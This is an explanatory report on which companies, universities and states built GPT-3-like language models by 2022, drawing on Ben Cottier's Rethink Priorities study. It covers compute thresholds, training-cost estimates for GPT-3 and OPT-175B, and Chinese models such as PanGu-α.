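# Who has built GPT-3-like language models: companies, universities and states

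## What counts as a GPT-3-like model, and the 2022 finding about who built them

GPT-3 is a large language model that OpenAI, an American AI company, made public in May 2020. A language model predicts what comes next in a piece of text, and it can write whole articles by repeating that step. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI built GPT-3 and what it could do. The user types a prompt, which is an instruction usually followed by a few worked examples, and the model continues the pattern without any further training. Until then, teams that wanted a system to answer trivia or translate French generally had to train it further on thousands of labelled examples of that one task. With only examples in the prompt, GPT-3 answered 71.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, and beat specially trained systems that also had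 to answer without looking anything up. It did much worse on some other tests, such as ANLI, which asks whether one statement follows from another.

Other organisations had clear reasons to want a model like GPT-3. One such model could do the work of dozens of narrower ones, and the gains from making models larger looked predictable. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, ranging from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, and prediction error fell along a smooth curve as the amount of computing increased. A rival that spent as much on computing could therefore expect a model about as good. OpenAI kept GPT-3 itself and gave customers access through an API, a software link to its servers, so anyone who wanted to examine the model's internals or run it independently needed another model like it.

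Ben Cottier, then a fellow at the think tank Rethink Priorities, spent much of 2022 investigating which organisations had built GPT-3-like language models. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published that December, he concluded that, as far as public evidence showed, only well-funded AI companies had done so, sometimes in partnership with a university or a state. The scope of that claim depends on what counts as "GPT-3-like", and Cottier set the threshold by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

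### Parameters, tokens and the 6ND rule

A model of this kind is a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the input. Developers split the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the computer feeds in tokens, compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The developers save the final parameter values, called the model's weights, in a file, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

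For a model that uses every parameter on every token, a short calculation gives the total. Brown and colleagues set it out in an appendix. To make a prediction, the computer does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, so each token costs 2 FLOP per parameter. To learn from the error, it then works backwards through the model and computes two sets of derivatives, each about as expensive as the prediction was. That triples the bill, to 6 FLOP per parameter per token. With N parameters and D tokens, the compute C is:

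C ≈ 6ND

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues report 3.14 × 10²³ because they start from 174.6 billion parameters. The rule leaves out the attention operation, which relates tokens to one another and typically accounts for less than a tenth of the total. It also leaves out the experiments and failed attempts before the final training run.

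An outsider can therefore estimate the compute used to train a model from its published parameter count and number of training tokens, but needs both. PanGu-α, a Chinese model from Huawei and several partners, has 207 billion parameters, more than GPT-3. But its developers trained it on only about 40 billion tokens, which works out at 5 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a sixth of GPT-3's figure. Last Week in AI's *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town* gave a similar warning at the time that the bigger models that came after GPT-3 were not necessarily better.

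### Cottier's definition

Cottier called a model GPT-3-like if it met these conditions:

- it is a dense neural network;
- its developers trained it to predict text, one piece after the next;
- the training took at least 10²³ FLOP;
- there was enough training data to follow, roughly, the known scaling laws, which are curves relating a model's error to its size, data and compute.

A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. Cottier left out sparse models, which use only part of the network for each token and so can have a huge number of parameters but need only modest compute.

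A model counts as GPT-3-like if its training used at least about a third as much compute as GPT-3's. There is no upper limit, so much stronger models also count. The next-largest model in the GPT-3 family, with 13 billion parameters, is well below the threshold at 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-2 is also below it. *Tracking large scale AI models*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps records of such systems, uses the same threshold. A GPT-3-like model need not be a copy of GPT-3. Cottier used "replication" more narrowly, to mean training a new model from scratch on the same architecture, with the aim of reproducing the original, and scoring within two percentage points of it on shared benchmarks.

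Cottier was interested in capability but used training compute as a proxy for it, for several reasons. Compute is expensive, so developers try hard not to waste it. A language model's error also falls predictably, as an inverse power of training compute. Capability is hard to compare directly because developers report different benchmarks, and no test is obviously fair to both a model trained mostly on Chinese and one trained mostly on English. Compute can usually be estimated from basic facts about the training run.

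He also called the proxy flawed. One model he included, Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA-PT, meets the threshold, but its average score on tasks without worked examples appears to be lower than GPT-3's.

A bigger difficulty is that the exchange rate between compute and capability moves. In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google's parent company owns, published a revised scaling law. They estimated a model's error L as:

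L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

More parameters shrink the N term, and more tokens shrink the D term. For GPT-3 the N term is about 0.06 and the D term about 0.25, which suggests that OpenAI built a model much too large for the amount of text it used. Cottier found that the combination that needs the least compute to reach the same error, about 2.00, is 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, training that model takes 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP. So a model about as good as GPT-3 would only just qualify as GPT-3-like if its developers used the newer balance of parameters and tokens, and it would not qualify if they trained it slightly more efficiently.

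### The finding

Cottier put 85% confidence on the following claim. In the two years after GPT-3's publication, every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from one of two kinds of builder:

- a company that has machine learning research and development among its focus areas and more than $10 million in financial capital;
- such a company working with academia, a state entity, or both.

A state entity here is a government body, a state-funded laboratory or a public research agency. As of the 2022 finding, no university group, very small company, independent group or in-house state laboratory had built a publicly known GPT-3-like model on its own.

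The $10 million bar for a "well-funded" company is low, since training a model at this scale costs millions of dollars. A company counts as focused on machine learning if it has a dedicated research team in the field, however small a part of the business that team is. Google meets both criteria, and so does AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup that had raised a reported $34.5 million by the time it announced its model.

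The 85% is a personal judgement. Rethink Priorities estimated that the whole project took about 500 hours of research and included interviews or email exchanges with about 30 experts, around 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

To find the models, Cottier filtered a public database of machine learning systems for language models above 10²³ FLOP and checked by hand which were dense. He then asked other people, including Connor Leahy, a co-founder of EleutherAI, an independent research collective that had set out to reproduce GPT-3. Cottier also went through a list of recent Chinese models that two other researchers had compiled for a forthcoming paper, but he did not actively search beyond that. The cut-off was 1 September 2022, and thirteen models met the definition.

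### The thirteen models

In the table below, "over 10²³" records only that the model met Cottier's threshold.

| Model | Made public | Builder | Partners | Parameters | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OpenAI | Microsoft (hardware) | 175 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ |
| HyperCLOVA | May 2021 | Naver | none known | 204 billion | **weak:** 0.5 to 6.9 × 10²³ |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | August 2021 | AI21 Labs | none known | 178 billion | over 10²³ |
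| LaMDA-PT | September 2021 | Google | none known | 137 billion | over 10²³ |
| Yuan 1.0 | October 2021 | Inspur | none known | 245 billion | 3.5 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | Microsoft and NVIDIA | none known | 530 billion | over 10²³ |
| Gopher | December 2021 | DeepMind | none known | 280 billion | over 10²³ |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | December 2021 | Baidu | Peng Cheng Laboratory (state-sponsored; computing) | 260 billion | **weak:** probably close to GPT-3's |
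| Chinchilla | March 2022 | DeepMind | none known | 70 billion | same as Gopher |
| PaLM | April 2022 | Google | none known | 540 billion | over 10²³ |
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | Meta | none known | 175 billion | over 10²³ |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | BigScience, a research workshop that Hugging Face led | French state research agencies (computing); academics | 176 billion | over 10²³ |
| GLM-130B | August 2022 | Tsinghua University | Zhipu.AI (computing) | 130 billion | over 10²³ |

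Companies built ten of the thirteen models without an academic or state partner. Four of those ten came from Google and DeepMind, which have the same parent company, so there were fewer than thirteen independent successes. Universities or state bodies worked with companies on the other three.

DeepMind was the first to follow OpenAI. Gopher finished training in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3 came out, and its developers reported that it beat the previous best result on 100 tasks, 81% of those they compared. Geoffrey Irving, the last author on the Gopher paper, told Cottier that DeepMind had already begun scaling up its language models and that GPT-3 added "an organizational push".

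Google took longer. PaLM, which is clearly stronger than GPT-3, probably finished training around November 2021. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that laboratories like Google had the resources even before OpenAI did, but that she could not say whether building such a model would have been a priority. Google's late entry in the list therefore reflects a late decision to build rather than a lack of resources. Microsoft had held the record for model size before GPT-3 and had supplied the cluster on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, so its work with NVIDIA on Megatron-Turing NLG continued an existing line of research. Inspur, a large Chinese technology company, trained Yuan 1.0 on Chinese text with slightly more compute than GPT-3, and Cottier found no sign of direct government or university help.

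HyperCLOVA, from the South Korean internet company Naver, is the least certain entry. The Akronomicon, an online database, gives its compute as 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, which would put it under the threshold, but cites no source. Naver's announcement mentions 560 billion tokens, which gives 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND rule, more than ten times as much. Extrapolating from a smaller HyperCLOVA model that Naver's researchers had documented in detail gives about 6 × 10²³. Cottier settled on 5 × 10²³ and kept the model in, though he was only 50% confident that it was at least as powerful as GPT-3. ERNIE 3.0 Titan is also uncertain, because Baidu's researchers were unclear about how much compute they had used. Cottier inferred a figure near GPT-3's from the comparisons they drew.

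Neither case weakens the finding much. Naver and Baidu are large companies, and the pattern would be the same without their models.

GLM-130B matters more, because a university group developed it. It fits the pattern only if Zhipu.AI, the Chinese startup that sponsored the computing, had more than $10 million. Cottier searched for ten minutes, found no figure, and reasoned that a company able to sponsor the whole training run most likely had that much. He is probably right, but the argument is nearly circular, because his evidence that the company had enough money is that it sponsored the training.

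EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B came closest to meeting the definition among models from independent groups. It took an estimated 9.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is 7% below the threshold. That margin is far smaller than the uncertainty in Cottier's compute estimates, which is generally a factor of two in either direction. GPT-NeoX-20B performs clearly worse than GPT-3, which is a good reason to rank it lower, but benchmark performance is not part of the definition. If the threshold had been 9 × 10²² FLOP, EleutherAI, which used donated hardware, would very likely have been an exception to Cottier's claim.

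### What the search could miss

Cottier warned that his database was incomplete and that its sources were not necessarily the most reliable available. Another model from a rich company would not change the finding, but one from a university, an independent group or a state laboratory working alone would overturn it.

Leahy told Cottier about two models that Cottier had not come across: mGPT, a 13-billion-parameter model from the majority state-owned Russian bank Sber, and a 6.8-billion-parameter Japanese model, probably built by a single developer. Neither was close to GPT-3's level. But one well-connected contact had found two models that the database search had missed, both from outside the English-speaking world, and there is no particular reason to think they were the only ones. For the large HyperCLOVA model, Cottier relied on a machine translation of Naver's Korean announcement.

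The database filter also missed some models, because a search for entries above 10²³ FLOP won't find a model if its developers never disclosed the compute or the numbers needed to estimate it. Cottier also excluded models that seemed unlikely to reach the threshold, for instance because they had fewer than 20 billion parameters. That was reasonable while developers kept to GPT-3's ratio of parameters to training data. It is riskier under the newer scaling law, because the 15-billion-parameter model in Cottier's calculation would meet the compute threshold but could still be excluded for its size. Amazon's AlexaTM 20B, which Cottier cites as having roughly the same proportions as that model, outperformed GPT-3 on two benchmarks and is not among the thirteen. Since Amazon built it, including it would not have changed the pattern of who built these models.

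The claim covers only "publicly known" models because some developers keep their models secret. Companies did hold finished models back. Gopher was a year old when DeepMind published it, and Rethink Priorities estimated that the paper could have appeared nine months sooner. In September 2022 there were probably some GPT-3-like models known only to their developers. Academics get credit by publishing, so university groups have much less reason to hide a model. The absence of a publicly known, purely academic model is therefore fairly good evidence that there wasn't one.

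The evidence on states is weaker. Cottier thought in-house state laboratories may have been able to build a GPT-3-like model in those two years. He also found it plausible that intelligence agencies had done so in secret, although he knew of no such project. He inferred from BLOOM, PanGu-α and ERNIE 3.0 Titan that governments preferred to sponsor organisations that already had the talent, but he was highly uncertain about this. The backers of those three projects were also content for the public to know about them.

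## OpenAI, Meta and AI21 Labs: what it cost a company to train one

Cottier's finding sets a threshold of $10 million in capital, and whether that threshold is right depends on what a GPT-3-like model cost to train. He estimated the cost from chips, running times and rental prices. The most useful comparison is between GPT-3 and OPT-175B, which Meta built two years later to replicate it. OPT-175B has the same number of parameters and nearly the same design, so most of the difference in cost comes from the chips, the software and what people had learned in between.

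### GPT-3 on Microsoft's computers

Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on NVIDIA V100 chips in Microsoft's cluster, with fast connections between them. The V100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many multiplications at once. According to Cottier, it has 32 gigabytes of memory. GPT-3's parameters fill 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, so holding them takes eleven V100s. Training takes several times more memory, because it also stores running averages for every parameter.

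OpenAI's engineers therefore split the network across chips, giving different layers to different chips and also dividing up the large multiplications inside each layer. The chips had to swap partial results constantly, and they did no useful work while they waited. According to the figures Cottier found, OpenAI's V100s did only about 21% of the arithmetic they could do in theory.

Preparing the training text also took work. Brown and colleagues began with 45 terabytes of compressed web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive. They kept the pages that most resembled good reference texts and removed near-duplicates, which left 570 gigabytes. They then added two collections of books, English Wikipedia and a set of web pages gathered by following links. They drew on the better sources more often, so training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times on average but used less than half of the Common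 Crawl text.

Training GPT-3 took roughly a hundred times as much compute as training the largest GPT-2. The team tried to remove training text that overlapped with its benchmark tests, but a bug left some of it in. Brown and colleagues found the bug too late and judged that retraining would cost too much, so OpenAI trained the full-size model only once, even with Microsoft's hardware. They instead estimated how much the overlap had inflated each score.

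### Meta's attempt to replicate it

In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) describe models they built to match the GPT-3 family in size and performance, so that outside researchers could examine the internals of such a model. They gave the weights of the largest, OPT-175B, to researchers who applied.

Meta's researchers copied most of OpenAI's published settings to make unstable training less likely. They took their method for setting the parameters' starting values from Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's public code for training large language models. Part of their text came from the Pile, EleutherAI's public collection, but they left out some portions that had caused sudden jumps in the size of the gradients in test runs with a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

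Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 NVIDIA A100s, the successor to the V100, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. Its engineers combined two ways of dividing the work. In the first, groups of chips process different pieces of text, and each chip stores only a slice of the model and fetches the rest when needed. The second, from Megatron-LM, splits each large multiplication among several chips. Each chip reached up to 147 trillion operations a second. At that rate, the 992 chips would process the 300 billion tokens Meta planned for in about 25 days.

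Training took longer than that, with Cottier putting it at 33 days and the whole project, from start to finished model, at 78. Zhang and colleagues describe about two months of hardware trouble that forced at least 35 manual restarts and, by their estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. At each manual restart, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and went back to the last saved copy of the model. In all, they swapped out more than 100 machines, in a cluster that would have had 124 at the usual eight chips per machine.

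At times the model's prediction error also shot up and did not come back down. The engineers learned to restart from an earlier saved copy with a lower learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the parameters smaller. They noticed that before or during these spikes, the numbers coming out of the model's last layer grew sharply, and a multiplier that keeps tiny values from rounding to zero collapsed. So they chose restart points where the multiplier had not collapsed and the last layer's numbers were about to shrink.

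Meta's team also made other changes during the run. They tried a simpler optimisation method, but progress soon stalled and they went back to the old one. Switching to a newer version of Megatron-LM made the run steadier and faster. Meta published the team's logbook of these changes, and Zhang and colleagues say that earlier papers had generally left out such details.

This kind of knowledge saves money, because a company pays for rented GPUs even when training makes no progress. Google Cloud charged $2.93 an hour for an A100 when Cottier made his estimate, so renting 992 of them would cost about $70,000 a day.

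### Did OPT-175B match GPT-3?

Zhang and colleagues called OPT-175B "comparable to GPT-3". They tested their models on 16 standard tasks with OpenAI's prompts. Without worked examples, OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on ten of the tasks. It fell behind on ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, and on MultiRC, a reading test. On three other tasks, scores for both OPT and GPT-3 varied erratically between model sizes because the test sets had only 56, 104 and 277 questions. With worked examples, OPT performed about as well as GPT-3 on average according to the paper's main text, but lagged behind according to the caption to the chart of the same results.

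Some of the gap may come from how the two companies ran the tests. Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce OpenAI's published MultiRC result even when they ran GPT-3 itself through the API.

Cottier counted OPT-175B as the first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3; EleutherAI had tried and fallen short. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, OPT-175B was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3, which only just met his limit of two percentage points. He had chosen that limit partly because Meta described the model as comparable to GPT-3, so his test was not fully independent of Meta's own assessment.

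Readers of Cottier's report objected that people who had used both models found OPT-175B much worse than GPT-3, and one added that some rated it below the far smaller GPT-NeoX-20B. Those users may have been comparing OPT with the much-improved version of GPT-3 that OpenAI was selling through its API by 2022. Cottier did not think the difference between versions mattered much, because Meta's main tests used OpenAI's original scores from 2020. That is fair for the benchmarks, but it doesn't tell us which version the users had compared with OPT.

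Zhang and colleagues themselves noticed that OPT-175B handles direct instructions badly. It tends to write a dialogue that begins with the instruction instead of carrying it out. It also gets stuck repeating itself. Faults like these annoy users but hardly show up in multiple-choice tests.

Cottier replied to the objectors that he probably would not have called OPT-175B a successful replication had he started the project again, and in January 2023 he added a note that it was very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3. That seems right, though nobody has shown why it is less capable. The training text is one possible cause. Meta had about 180 billion tokens for a run planned at 300 billion, so it would have trained on much of the text more than once, whereas OpenAI had about 500 billion tokens.

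This means the cheaper of the two models was probably also the worse one. It doesn't change who counts as a builder, because Cottier defines a GPT-3-like model by compute.

### The two bills

Cottier estimated the following costs, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
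| All computing, including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The $12 million figure for GPT-3 is an estimate of what the computing was worth. Microsoft provided the machines, so OpenAI may have paid a different amount.

The estimates for a project's total computing cost are much less certain than those for the final run. Cottier assumed that a project uses about three times as much computing as its final run, with a range of two to five. He based this on his own judgement and on one researcher at an industry laboratory, who thought that preliminary work takes at least as much computing as the final run, and that a team learning from scratch might need ten times as much. The totals in the table are more than three times the final run, presumably because he combined whole ranges rather than midpoints.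 Zhang and colleagues estimated the carbon emissions of OPT's final run at 75 tons, and the total with test runs and downtime at roughly twice that. If money followed the same ratio, OPT-175B cost about $3.5 million in computing, which is below Cottier's range.

The final training run became about seven times cheaper in two years. Cottier attributed this mainly to better chips. An A100 cost about as much to rent as a V100, but it can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second, compared with the V100's 125 trillion, and has two and a half times the memory. He estimated that this could make it up to six times as efficient.

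That probably overstates how much the chips contributed. The extra V100s that a developer needs for their memory also do arithmetic, so the advantage in memory can't simply be multiplied by the advantage in speed. Cottier later said that he should also have mentioned utilisation, the share of a chip's top speed that a developer gets. OpenAI got about 26 trillion operations a second from each chip, 21% of the top speed of 125 trillion. Zhang and colleagues report up to 147 trillion for Meta, which is 47% of 312 trillion. Meta therefore got up to 5.6 times the speed from each chip, with a factor of 2.5 from faster chips and 2.2 from better utilisation. The larger memory also helps with utilisation, because a model on fewer chips wastes less time exchanging results. The 2.2 is rough, since developers measure utilisation in different ways.

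OpenAI did not release the code it used to train GPT-3, but public software helped other developers train similar models. NVIDIA published the first version of Megatron-LM in September 2019, and in April 2021 its researchers and others described how to combine several ways of splitting a model so that training works on thousands of chips. Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and the makers of BLOOM all used Megatron-LM. Sid Black, who did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that it was frustrating to use and extend but "really fast".

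Better software may also explain the smaller team. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that a participant at a workshop on GPT-3 compared work at this scale to experiments with large particle accelerators, which need many people with different kinds of expertise. Eleven people is a small team by that comparison, but Cottier counted only those who built the model or ran its main performance tests, and he generally allowed an error of 50% either way. Zhang and colleagues also thank nine others for clearing infrastructure problems. In the projects Cottier examined, about 40% of the core team worked on infrastructure, such as keeping the cluster running and splitting the model efficiently.

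The table excludes wages. Cottier estimated that ten engineers at $150,000 a year would cost $750,000 for six months. But good engineers might insist on contracts of one or two years, which would raise the wage bill to between $1.5 million and $3 million, about as much as OPT's final run cost.

### Why the same model can cost $1 million or $9 million

Cottier also wrote down a simple model of what a project spends on computing:

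B = K × Q × D × C / U

- B is the project's total budget for computing, in dollars.
- K is the total computing in the project divided by the computing in the final run. If K is 2, the team spends as much on experiments and failures as on the run that works.
- Q is the training compute of the final run, in FLOP.
- C is the price of one FLOP on a chip rented by the hour and running at top speed.
- D is the fraction of that rental price that the developer really pays. Cottier used 0.63 for a one-year commitment with Google Cloud and assumed 0.3 for a developer that owns its chips.
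- U is utilisation, as a fraction of top speed.

Q and C are the same for everyone who trains the same model on the same kind of chip. An A100 rents for $2.93 an hour and at top speed does 312 × 10¹² × 3,600 ≈ 1.12 × 10¹⁸ operations in that time, so C is about $2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ per FLOP. For GPT-3, Q is 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. Q × C is therefore about $0.82 million, which is what GPT-3's final run would have cost in 2022 on rented A100s running at top speed throughout.

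The other three letters depend on who is doing it. A leading laboratory with its own hardware, which gets the model right almost at once, might manage K = 2, U = 0.5 and D = 0.3:

B = 2 × 0.3 / 0.5 × $0.82 million ≈ $1 million

A less experienced team on rented chips might have K = 5, U = 0.3 and D = 0.63:

B = 5 × 0.63 / 0.3 × $0.82 million ≈ $8.6 million

The second team pays almost nine times as much for the same model. More trial and error multiplies its cost by 2.5, renting chips instead of owning them by 2.1, and lower utilisation by 1.7. Skilled engineers can reduce the first and last of these. They avoid some failed runs because they already know which settings make training unstable, and they get more computation out of each hour by keeping a thousand chips busy.

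Cottier thought that only the top laboratories could reach the first set of values. He knew of only one model with a utilisation of about 0.5, Google's PaLM (58% or 46%, depending on the measure). He guessed that four people with a combined two years of full-time experience on models with billions of parameters could reach the second set. In his conclusions he rounded the budgets up to $2 million (range $0.5–5 million) and $10 million (range $3–30 million), and said he was 70% confident that his conclusions were broadly right.

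The formula also roughly reproduces Cottier's estimates for both models. With U = 0.47 and the full rental price (D = 1), it puts OPT's final run at $1.74 million, almost exactly his figure. For GPT-3, with V100s at the same hourly price and 21% utilisation, it gives a little under $10 million, not far from his $12 million. His OPT figure therefore assumes that Meta paid close to the list price. If Meta used its own chips at D = 0.3, the final run cost about $0.5 million, far below his range of $1.5 million to $2.3 million. That range seems too narrow, because it covers the uncertainty about the run much better than the uncertainty about what Meta paid per chip-hour.

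Cottier called the cost model flawed because of its simplicity. Utilisation does not rise in a straight line with experience, and the formula leaves out how long a project takes and how hard it is to set up an organisation to run it. A more serious problem for judging who can build language models is that the $1 million figure applies only to a laboratory that has already spent a great deal. It assumes that the laboratory has bought a cluster (D = 0.3) and trained a similar model before (K = 2). Everyone else faces a bill nearer to $9 million, which Cottier thought was out of reach for a team outside an industry laboratory unless somebody sponsored the computing.

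### A threefold saving from a different recipe

Q fell in March 2022, although the formula treats it as fixed. DeepMind's revised scaling law, usually called the Chinchilla law after the model DeepMind trained to demonstrate it, favours smaller models and more text. Cottier's cheapest equivalent of GPT-3 has 15 billion parameters, about a twelfth as many as the original, and about four times as many training tokens, so it needs about a third of the compute.

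The predicted error stays the same because the law's term for parameters rises from 0.06 to 0.14 and its term for text falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.17.

With a third of the compute, Q × C drops from $0.82 million to about $0.27 million. The experienced laboratory in the example above would need about $0.3 million in all, and the inexperienced team about $2.9 million. Cottier estimated the cost of the final run alone at $0.29 million ($0.12–0.78 million) on a developer's own hardware and $0.96 million ($0.38–2.6 million) on rented chips without a discount.

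A model with 15 billion parameters is also easier to engineer. The parameters take up 30 gigabytes, so they fit on a single 80-gigabyte A100. Training still needs many chips, but the model needs far less splitting between them. However, the developer must find over a trillion tokens of decent text, more than six times what Meta collected for OPT. Cottier thought this was a much smaller obstacle than the computing and the engineering.

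He warned that equal predicted error does not guarantee equal scores on particular tasks. However, DeepMind had already tested the approach at a larger scale. It trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters, and Chinchilla performed significantly better.

The saving came too late for Meta, which had finished training OPT-175B in January 2022. Cottier expected the saving to lead many more organisations to train GPT-3-like models. Based on cost alone, he guessed that about 100 more would do so by August 2024, but he lowered this to 20 to account for the shortage of people who know how.

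### AI21 Labs and the $10 million line

Meta and Microsoft are so rich that their models are little evidence of the minimum a company needs to train a GPT-3-like model. AI21 Labs is a better test. Cottier estimated that it finished training Jurassic-1-Jumbo around June 2021, about a year after OpenAI published GPT-3. He judged the two models similar in performance. AI21 Labs kept the weights private and sold access through its own API.

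AI21 Labs changed GPT-3's design when it built Jurassic-1-Jumbo. *LLMCarbon* (2023), a study of the carbon footprint of language models, lists 76 layers for Jurassic-1-Jumbo and 96 for GPT-3, with wider layers in Jurassic-1-Jumbo. Its vocabulary, the set of tokens it can use, has 256,000 entries, compared with about 51,000 for GPT-3. A vocabulary with more whole words and phrases lets a model read or write the same passage in fewer tokens, and so in fewer steps. AI21 Labs therefore had people who could redesign a model at this scale as well as train one from an existing design, though it too relied on Megatron-LM and on DeepSpeed, a similar public tool from Microsoft.

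Cottier gives two figures for how much money the company had raised. He calls it a startup of roughly $10 million in one heading and writes "~$10 millions raised" elsewhere, but in his entry on the model itself he gives $34.5 million. The second is the better figure to use because it is specific, dated and taken from a news report of the time, while the first looks like shorthand for "tens of millions". By April 2022 the total had reached $118.5 million.

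So AI21 Labs was at more than three times the threshold when it announced its model. Cottier thought it had spent a few million dollars on training, which he called a huge investment for the company. If it spent $6 million on computing, his estimate for OPT-175B, that was about a sixth of all the money it had raised.

Whether a company with only $10 million could have done the same depends on whom it could hire. The middle case in Cottier's cost model is a startup with at least that much capital and four engineers who have each spent a year training models with billions of parameters. With K = 4, U = 0.4 and D = 0.35, which requires owned chips or a three-year rental commitment, it would spend about $2.9 million on computing and have enough left for wages. With the less experienced team's values, it would spend $8.6 million on computing, leaving $1.4 million of the $10 million for everything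 else, including its engineers.

No known case tests Cottier's funding threshold. Among the builders in the 2022 survey whose funding is documented, AI21 Labs had the least. Hugging Face, the company behind BLOOM, had reportedly raised $40 million, and Cottier had no figure for Zhipu.AI. A threshold of $30 million would have fitted the documented cases equally well, and his lower figure rests on the cost model. The threshold also applies to the period before the Chinchilla law. Following that law, even the inexperienced team would need only about $2.9 million for computing, so a company with well under $10 million could have afforded to try.

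## China: Huawei, Baidu, Tsinghua University and the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory

In China, companies worked with universities and a state-backed laboratory to build GPT-3-like models, whereas Meta and AI21 Labs each built one without an academic or state partner. Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment and AI chips, developed PanGu-α with the startup Recurrent AI, Peking University and Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed research centre in Shenzhen. Baidu, best known for its search engine, trained ERNIE 3.0 Titan partly on Peng Cheng Laboratory's computers. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing built GLM-130B with computing power from Zhipu.AI, a startup that came out of the university.

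Cottier counted ERNIE 3.0 Titan and GLM-130B among his thirteen GPT-3-like models and left PanGu-α out.

| | PanGu-α | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | GLM-130B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made public | April 2021 | December 2021 | August 2022 |
| Parameters | 207 billion | 260 billion | 130 billion |
| Chips | up to 2,048 Huawei Ascend 910s | NVIDIA V100s at Baidu, Ascend 910s at Peng Cheng Laboratory | 768 NVIDIA A100s, through Zhipu.AI |
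| Staff | Huawei and partners; exact split unknown | 25 authors from Baidu, 4 from Peng Cheng Laboratory | 15 authors from Tsinghua, 2 from Zhipu.AI, 1 from both |
| Training text | public datasets, web pages, e-books, news | Baidu's own collection | two public collections and the team's own web crawl |
| Money | undisclosed | undisclosed | Zhipu.AI and state research grants |
| Estimated compute (FLOP) | probably 5 × 10²² | unknown | 3.1 × 10²³ |

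### PanGu-α: a very large model with little training

Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) say they built PanGu-α because OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through its API and had trained it mainly on English. They wanted a Chinese model of that size for public research. When they published, eleven months after GPT-3, they believed theirs was the largest Chinese language model.

The team trained the model on Huawei's cloud platform, using Huawei's chips and software. The model fills about 750 gigabytes, and AI chips of the time held 30 to 40, so the team had to divide it up. They cut its 64 layers into 16 groups of four, split the large multiplications inside each layer eight ways, and ran 16 copies of this arrangement on different text. This took 16 × 8 × 16 = 2,048 Ascend 910 chips, Huawei's alternative to NVIDIA's GPUs. Huawei's MindSpore software managed the split.

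The team collected nearly 80 terabytes of text from publicly available sources and kept 1.1 terabytes. About two thirds of that came from Common Crawl and most of the rest from e-books. They dropped web pages that were less than 60% Chinese characters, and any page with more than three words from a list of 724 "sensitive" words.

The partners' roles are less clear. Zeng, Ren and colleagues thank Peking University, two Huawei research groups and Peng Cheng Laboratory for their support, but they do not mention Recurrent AI or say who owned or paid for the cluster. The laboratory probably supplied researchers. The paper's first author is Wei Zeng, and Baidu's paper on ERNIE 3.0 Titan, published eight months later, lists a Wei Zeng at Peng Cheng Laboratory.

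*Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) reports that Huawei's team stopped training PanGu-α after 40 billion tokens, and treats this as a sign that a shortage of computing power held some Chinese models back. Stopping there left the model at half of Cottier's threshold. The shortage was partly the team's choice, because it moved half of the chips to other experiments midway through the run.

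DeepMind's 2022 scaling law gives a rough idea of how much the shortage of training text matters. The law predicts an error of 2.19 for PanGu-α. The part due to limited parameters is about 0.06, the same as for GPT-3, but the part due to limited text is 0.44, against GPT-3's 0.25. A model with only 3 billion parameters would reach the same error as PanGu-α if trained on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, and would need a tenth of the compute. DeepMind did not fit the law to Chinese text, so the exact numbers don't apply to PanGu-α. Even so, PanGu-α's larger size is almost no guide to whether it was better than GPT-3.

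Zeng, Ren and colleagues ran their question-answering and reading tests only on two smaller versions, with 2.6 and 13 billion parameters, so the benchmarks don't settle the question either. For the largest model, they report its prediction error, which was lower than the smaller models', and samples of its poetry, dialogue and fiction.

The figure of 40 billion tokens is uncertain. Zeng, Ren and colleagues list 130,000 training steps on 2,048 passages each, then another 130,000 on 1,024 passages each, with 1,024 tokens per passage. That comes to 409 billion tokens and 5.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which would put PanGu-α well above GPT-3 in training compute. Their table of how often training went through each source implies more than 300 billion tokens. These tables may describe the run the team had planned rather than the one it completed. The step counts may instead contain an extra zero, since 13,000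 steps of each kind would give 41 billion tokens, but that would not explain the table of sources.

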